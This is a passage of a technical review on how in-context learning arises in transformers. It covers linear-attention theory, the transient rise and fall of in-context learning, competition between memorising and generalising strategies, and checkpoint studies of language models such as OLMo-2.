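where $H$ is the covariance of the inputs, $\psi^2$ the variance of the true weights and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts roughly how many of the $d^2$ entries of $\Gamma$ training has had time to fit. A larger learning rate in pre-training shrinks the first part faster but increases the second.

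If the inputs vary equally in all directions, $D_{\text{eff}}$ reaches $d^2$, and the excess error falls roughly as $d^2/T$. With 20 dimensions, the layer then needs many times 400 tasks. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound becomes $(N^2+\log^2 T)/T$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on the number of dimensions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small number of tasks can be enough, but this depends on the inputs being concentrated in a few directions. Because each task supplies only one prompt, the result also can't distinguish the effect of having too few tasks from that of having too few prompts.

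Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, do separate them. They fit a similar layer to a fixed set of $n$ training prompts drawn from $k$ tasks, with $\ell$ demonstrations in each prompt, and calculate its error when all these numbers are large. As in the related formula of Letey and colleagues, the error depends on three ratios:

$$\alpha=\frac{\ell}{d},\qquad \kappa=\frac{k}{d},\qquad \tau=\frac{n}{d^2}.$$

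The number of demonstrations must scale with $d$ because they have to determine $d$ unknown weights. The number of tasks must also scale with $d$ so that the layer can learn how weight vectors vary in every direction. The number of training prompts must scale with $d^2$ because $\Gamma$ has about $d^2$ entries.

When prompts are very long and tasks very numerous, the error on new tasks simplifies to

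$$\begin{cases}1-\tau+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\tau} & \text{if }\tau<1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1} & \text{if }\tau>1,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise and the labels otherwise have variance 1. The error grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d^2$, where the layer has just enough entries to fit every training label exactly, and falls again with more data. This is another double descent, now in the number of training prompts.

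The formula can be split to show what kind of error this is. With fewer than $d^2$ prompts, the average of $\Gamma$ over all the training sets one might have drawn is $\tau$ times the correct matrix, so the average step is too short. The rest of the error comes from the random way in which a particular training set distorts $\Gamma$. With $\rho=0.01$, and leaving out the label noise that no method could predict, the two parts are:

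| Training prompts, as a multiple of $d^2$ | Error from a short average step | Error from random distortion of $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |

The random distortion is noise caused by limited pre-training. It varies between training runs but not between prompts, because the weights are fixed once training ends and the same distorted preconditioner is then applied to every set of demonstrations. In this limit, the prompts are so long that the gradient has no noise.

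With shorter prompts, the distortion of $\Gamma$ caused by too little pre-training can also dampen or amplify the gradient noise that reaches the prediction, because $\Gamma$ multiplies both signal and noise. Compared with the correct matrix, a layer trained on $0.5d^2$ prompts passes on about half the noise variance, and one trained on $0.99d^2$ prompts passes on about twice as much.

The amplification occurs near the peak of the double descent, where language models are unlikely to be. Lu and colleagues note that language models train mostly on fresh text, with little repetition, and that the peak would probably not appear in that setting. They found the peak in small softmax transformers trained for thousands of passes on fixed data. The number of prompts at the peak also grew roughly as $d^2$ in these models, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13.

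Task diversity has its own threshold in this theory. If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks' weight vectors can't cover every direction. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, half the variance of a new weight vector lies in directions that no training task used. Lu and colleagues measure the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With long prompts and abundant training prompts, the gap is proportional to $1-\kappa$ when $\kappa$, the number of tasks per dimension, is below 1, and vanishes once $\kappa$ reaches 1.

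That is about 2,000 times fewer tasks than the eight-layer transformer needed. The thresholds are defined differently, but capacity probably explains much of the difference. A single linear layer has little opportunity to memorise because its one matrix can't store a list of separate weight vectors, whereas a deeper model can store many. The smaller transformer's lower threshold fits this explanation.

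### In-context learning can appear and then fade

Raventós and colleagues found that, below their threshold, the small transformer behaved like ridge regression before it memorised the training tasks. Its distance from ridge regression shrank early in training, reached a minimum and then grew. The time to reach the minimum increased with the number of tasks, $M$, in proportion to about $M^{0.47}$, so 16 times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of 3.7.

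*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rise and fall of ICL in a classification task. Each prompt contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights. The test for ICL assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random within each prompt, which made memorised labels useless.

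Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back towards chance, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments on the same task did not show the decline because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million steps. Deeper models did not keep their in-context learning ability for longer. Training on more classes of character raised the peak and slowed the decline, and L2 regularisation, another penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline.

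This would not have been visible in the loss curve, because copying and memorising both solve the training task. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning in a simplified model with a gate that selects either an in-context or an in-weights predictor. They also report that fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts can bring out either behaviour.

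Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what replaces ICL in a two-layer transformer. The model eventually recalled from training which label belonged to the query's character, but it gave that answer reliably only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, regardless of which image it stood next to, so the final strategy was not plain memorisation. When a prompt swapped the labels of two familiar characters, the model gave the prompt's label earlier in training and the memorised label later.

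Both strategies used the same second layer, which finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint's behaviour hardly changed. The change took place in the first layer, whose attention heads at first carried information from each image to the label after it and later attended to their own positions. ICL persisted in another set-up, in which the query was identical to one of the images in the prompt rather than a different drawing of the same character.

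A late checkpoint that fails the random-label test therefore still uses the prompt. Its answers are wrong because it no longer uses the pairing of inputs and labels. This is a change of algorithm, and reducing gradient noise would not reverse it.

### Why training changes the strategy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these transitions as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They consider the memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, which in linear regression is ridge regression. The trained model's output is treated as a mixture of the two, with weights that depend on the number of training steps $N$ and the number of distinct tasks $D$. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

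$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss, and the last term penalises the extra complexity of storing all the tasks. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and they fit the constants $a$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the model's predictions.

Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the model generalises. As $N$ grows, evidence for memorising accumulates and may eventually outweigh the penalty. With $a=0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L=0.1$ and a penalty of 10, for example, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. Doubling the penalty delays the 50% point to 40,000 steps. More tasks raise the penalty and usually reduce the advantage of memorising, so the time until ICL fades grows faster than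 the number of tasks.

With only three fitted constants, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. It did about as well in two other settings, including a version of the image-label task that used random vectors as images. These tests used sequences from the training tasks, so they don't establish how well the formula predicts the transformers' answers on new tasks. The formula also describes only behaviour, and several different computations could produce either predictor.

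Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues extended training of their small model to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. In a simpler task, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. In their view, a sharp threshold partly reflects when researchers stop training. They allow an exception when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers. Memorising then has almost no advantage, and the drift could take unlimited time.

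### Checkpoints of language models

In language models, the first large change in ICL occurs when induction heads form. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "A B … A" it predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form abruptly early in training. The change appears as a bump in the overall loss curve, the only place where the curve is not convex, though single-layer models show no bump.

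*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) follows the same event in a small transformer trained on labelled examples. The model first learned to pick at random between the two labels in its prompt. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. A model at the earlier stage has learned which labels are possible but not which input each belongs to. It therefore gets half its answers wrong, and the errors look random, but they don't come from a noisy version of the right update.

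ICL improves less steadily later in pre-training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) tracked eight language models and found that their ICL performance fluctuated considerably as it emerged. Task recognition and task learning competed during training in all eight, for more than half the time in some. Two checkpoints with the same overall accuracy could therefore rely on task recognition and task learning to different degrees, and a drop in accuracy between checkpoints does not necessarily mean that the model's implicit updates have become noisier.

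Shen and colleagues compared checkpoints of GPT-J on news classification. Over the period they studied, ICL accuracy changed little while the attention weights kept changing steadily. They argue that ICL must therefore be compatible with many different weights, and that a proof for one particular setting of the weights doesn't explain it. This is a fair objection to reading the handmade constructions literally, but like the sparsity argument, it doesn't rule out gradient descent, because different weights can compute the same step. An average over all weights could also hide a subset that stays stable. A long stretch of further training hardly improved performance on this task, which is the more useful finding about the amount of pre-training.

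Language models acquire abilities in a fairly consistent order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 91 small in-context tasks on checkpoints from four families of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion tokens of pre-training. Copying came first, then simple string operations, then logic and simple world knowledge, and later multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. Tasks that combined two operations mostly emerged after both operations, though some combined tasks that involved reversing a string usually scored zero throughout.

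It is hard to identify a single level of pre-training at which ICL becomes reliable, because a model at a given checkpoint may copy perfectly but fail to convert a verb and capitalise the result. Both tasks have the same number of demonstrations, so the difference has more to do with which operations the model has learned than with how many examples it averages over.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the stages within a single kind of prompt. It tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, on prompts in which either two labels each appeared twice or four labels each appeared once. Copying a repeated label worked from the first checkpoint. When every label was unique, the model had to find the one that went with the query's class:

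| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Mostly withholds a label when none is repeated | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Already at 42 billion tokens |
| Retrieves the label for the query's class | Never, up to 4 trillion tokens | By 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy |

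The 1-billion-parameter model never learned the task in 4 trillion tokens, so more tokens alone may not be enough. In the larger model, the margin in favour of the correct label was 0.86 at 630 billion tokens and 0.72 at 3.9 trillion, so it did not improve with six times as much text.

Late in pre-training, the kind of text may matter more than the quantity. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) measured how often OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form of an answer first. The rate was 53% after 3.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. Training then moved to a second stage with a different mixture of data, and the rate rose to 64% within 5 billion tokens, then mostly stayed between 63% and 68%. The released model, which averages the weights of three second-stage runs, reached 69%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new data from that of the additional training, but 5 billion tokens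 is only about 0.1% of what the model had already been trained on.

### Does light pre-training make implicit gradients noisy?

In the earlier two-demonstration example, a layer with too small a learning rate had more bias and less noise. The same holds with 20 demonstrations, 20 dimensions and labels without noise, on the scale where always predicting 0 scores 1:

| What the layer has learned | Squared bias | Variance between sets |
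|---|---|---|
| To ignore the demonstrations and predict 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A single training task, which it applies to every prompt | 2 | 0 |
| A gradient step at half the best learning rate | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| A gradient step at the best learning rate | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The fully trained layer has the lowest error and the highest variance, so pre-training that teaches a model to use its demonstrations will normally increase gradient noise at first. Yao and colleagues' error curves for different numbers of training steps are compatible with this pattern, in which noise rises as error falls.

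Light pre-training could still raise the variance in other ways. One worked-out case is the distorted preconditioner near $n=d^2$, though it requires repeated passes over a fixed data set. A model partway between two strategies might switch between them depending on the demonstrations, which would make its answers erratic even without gradient noise. For language models, the most direct evidence is Jiang and colleagues' measurement on checkpoints of Amber, but that measurement doesn't isolate gradient noise.

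The possible causes call for different remedies. Averaging over many sets of demonstrations helps only with variance. It can't lengthen a step that is too short on every prompt, or make the model use input-label pairings that it ignores. More pre-training should lengthen the step. But a model that is memorising too few tasks needs a wider range of tasks, because further training on the same ones makes the problem worse.
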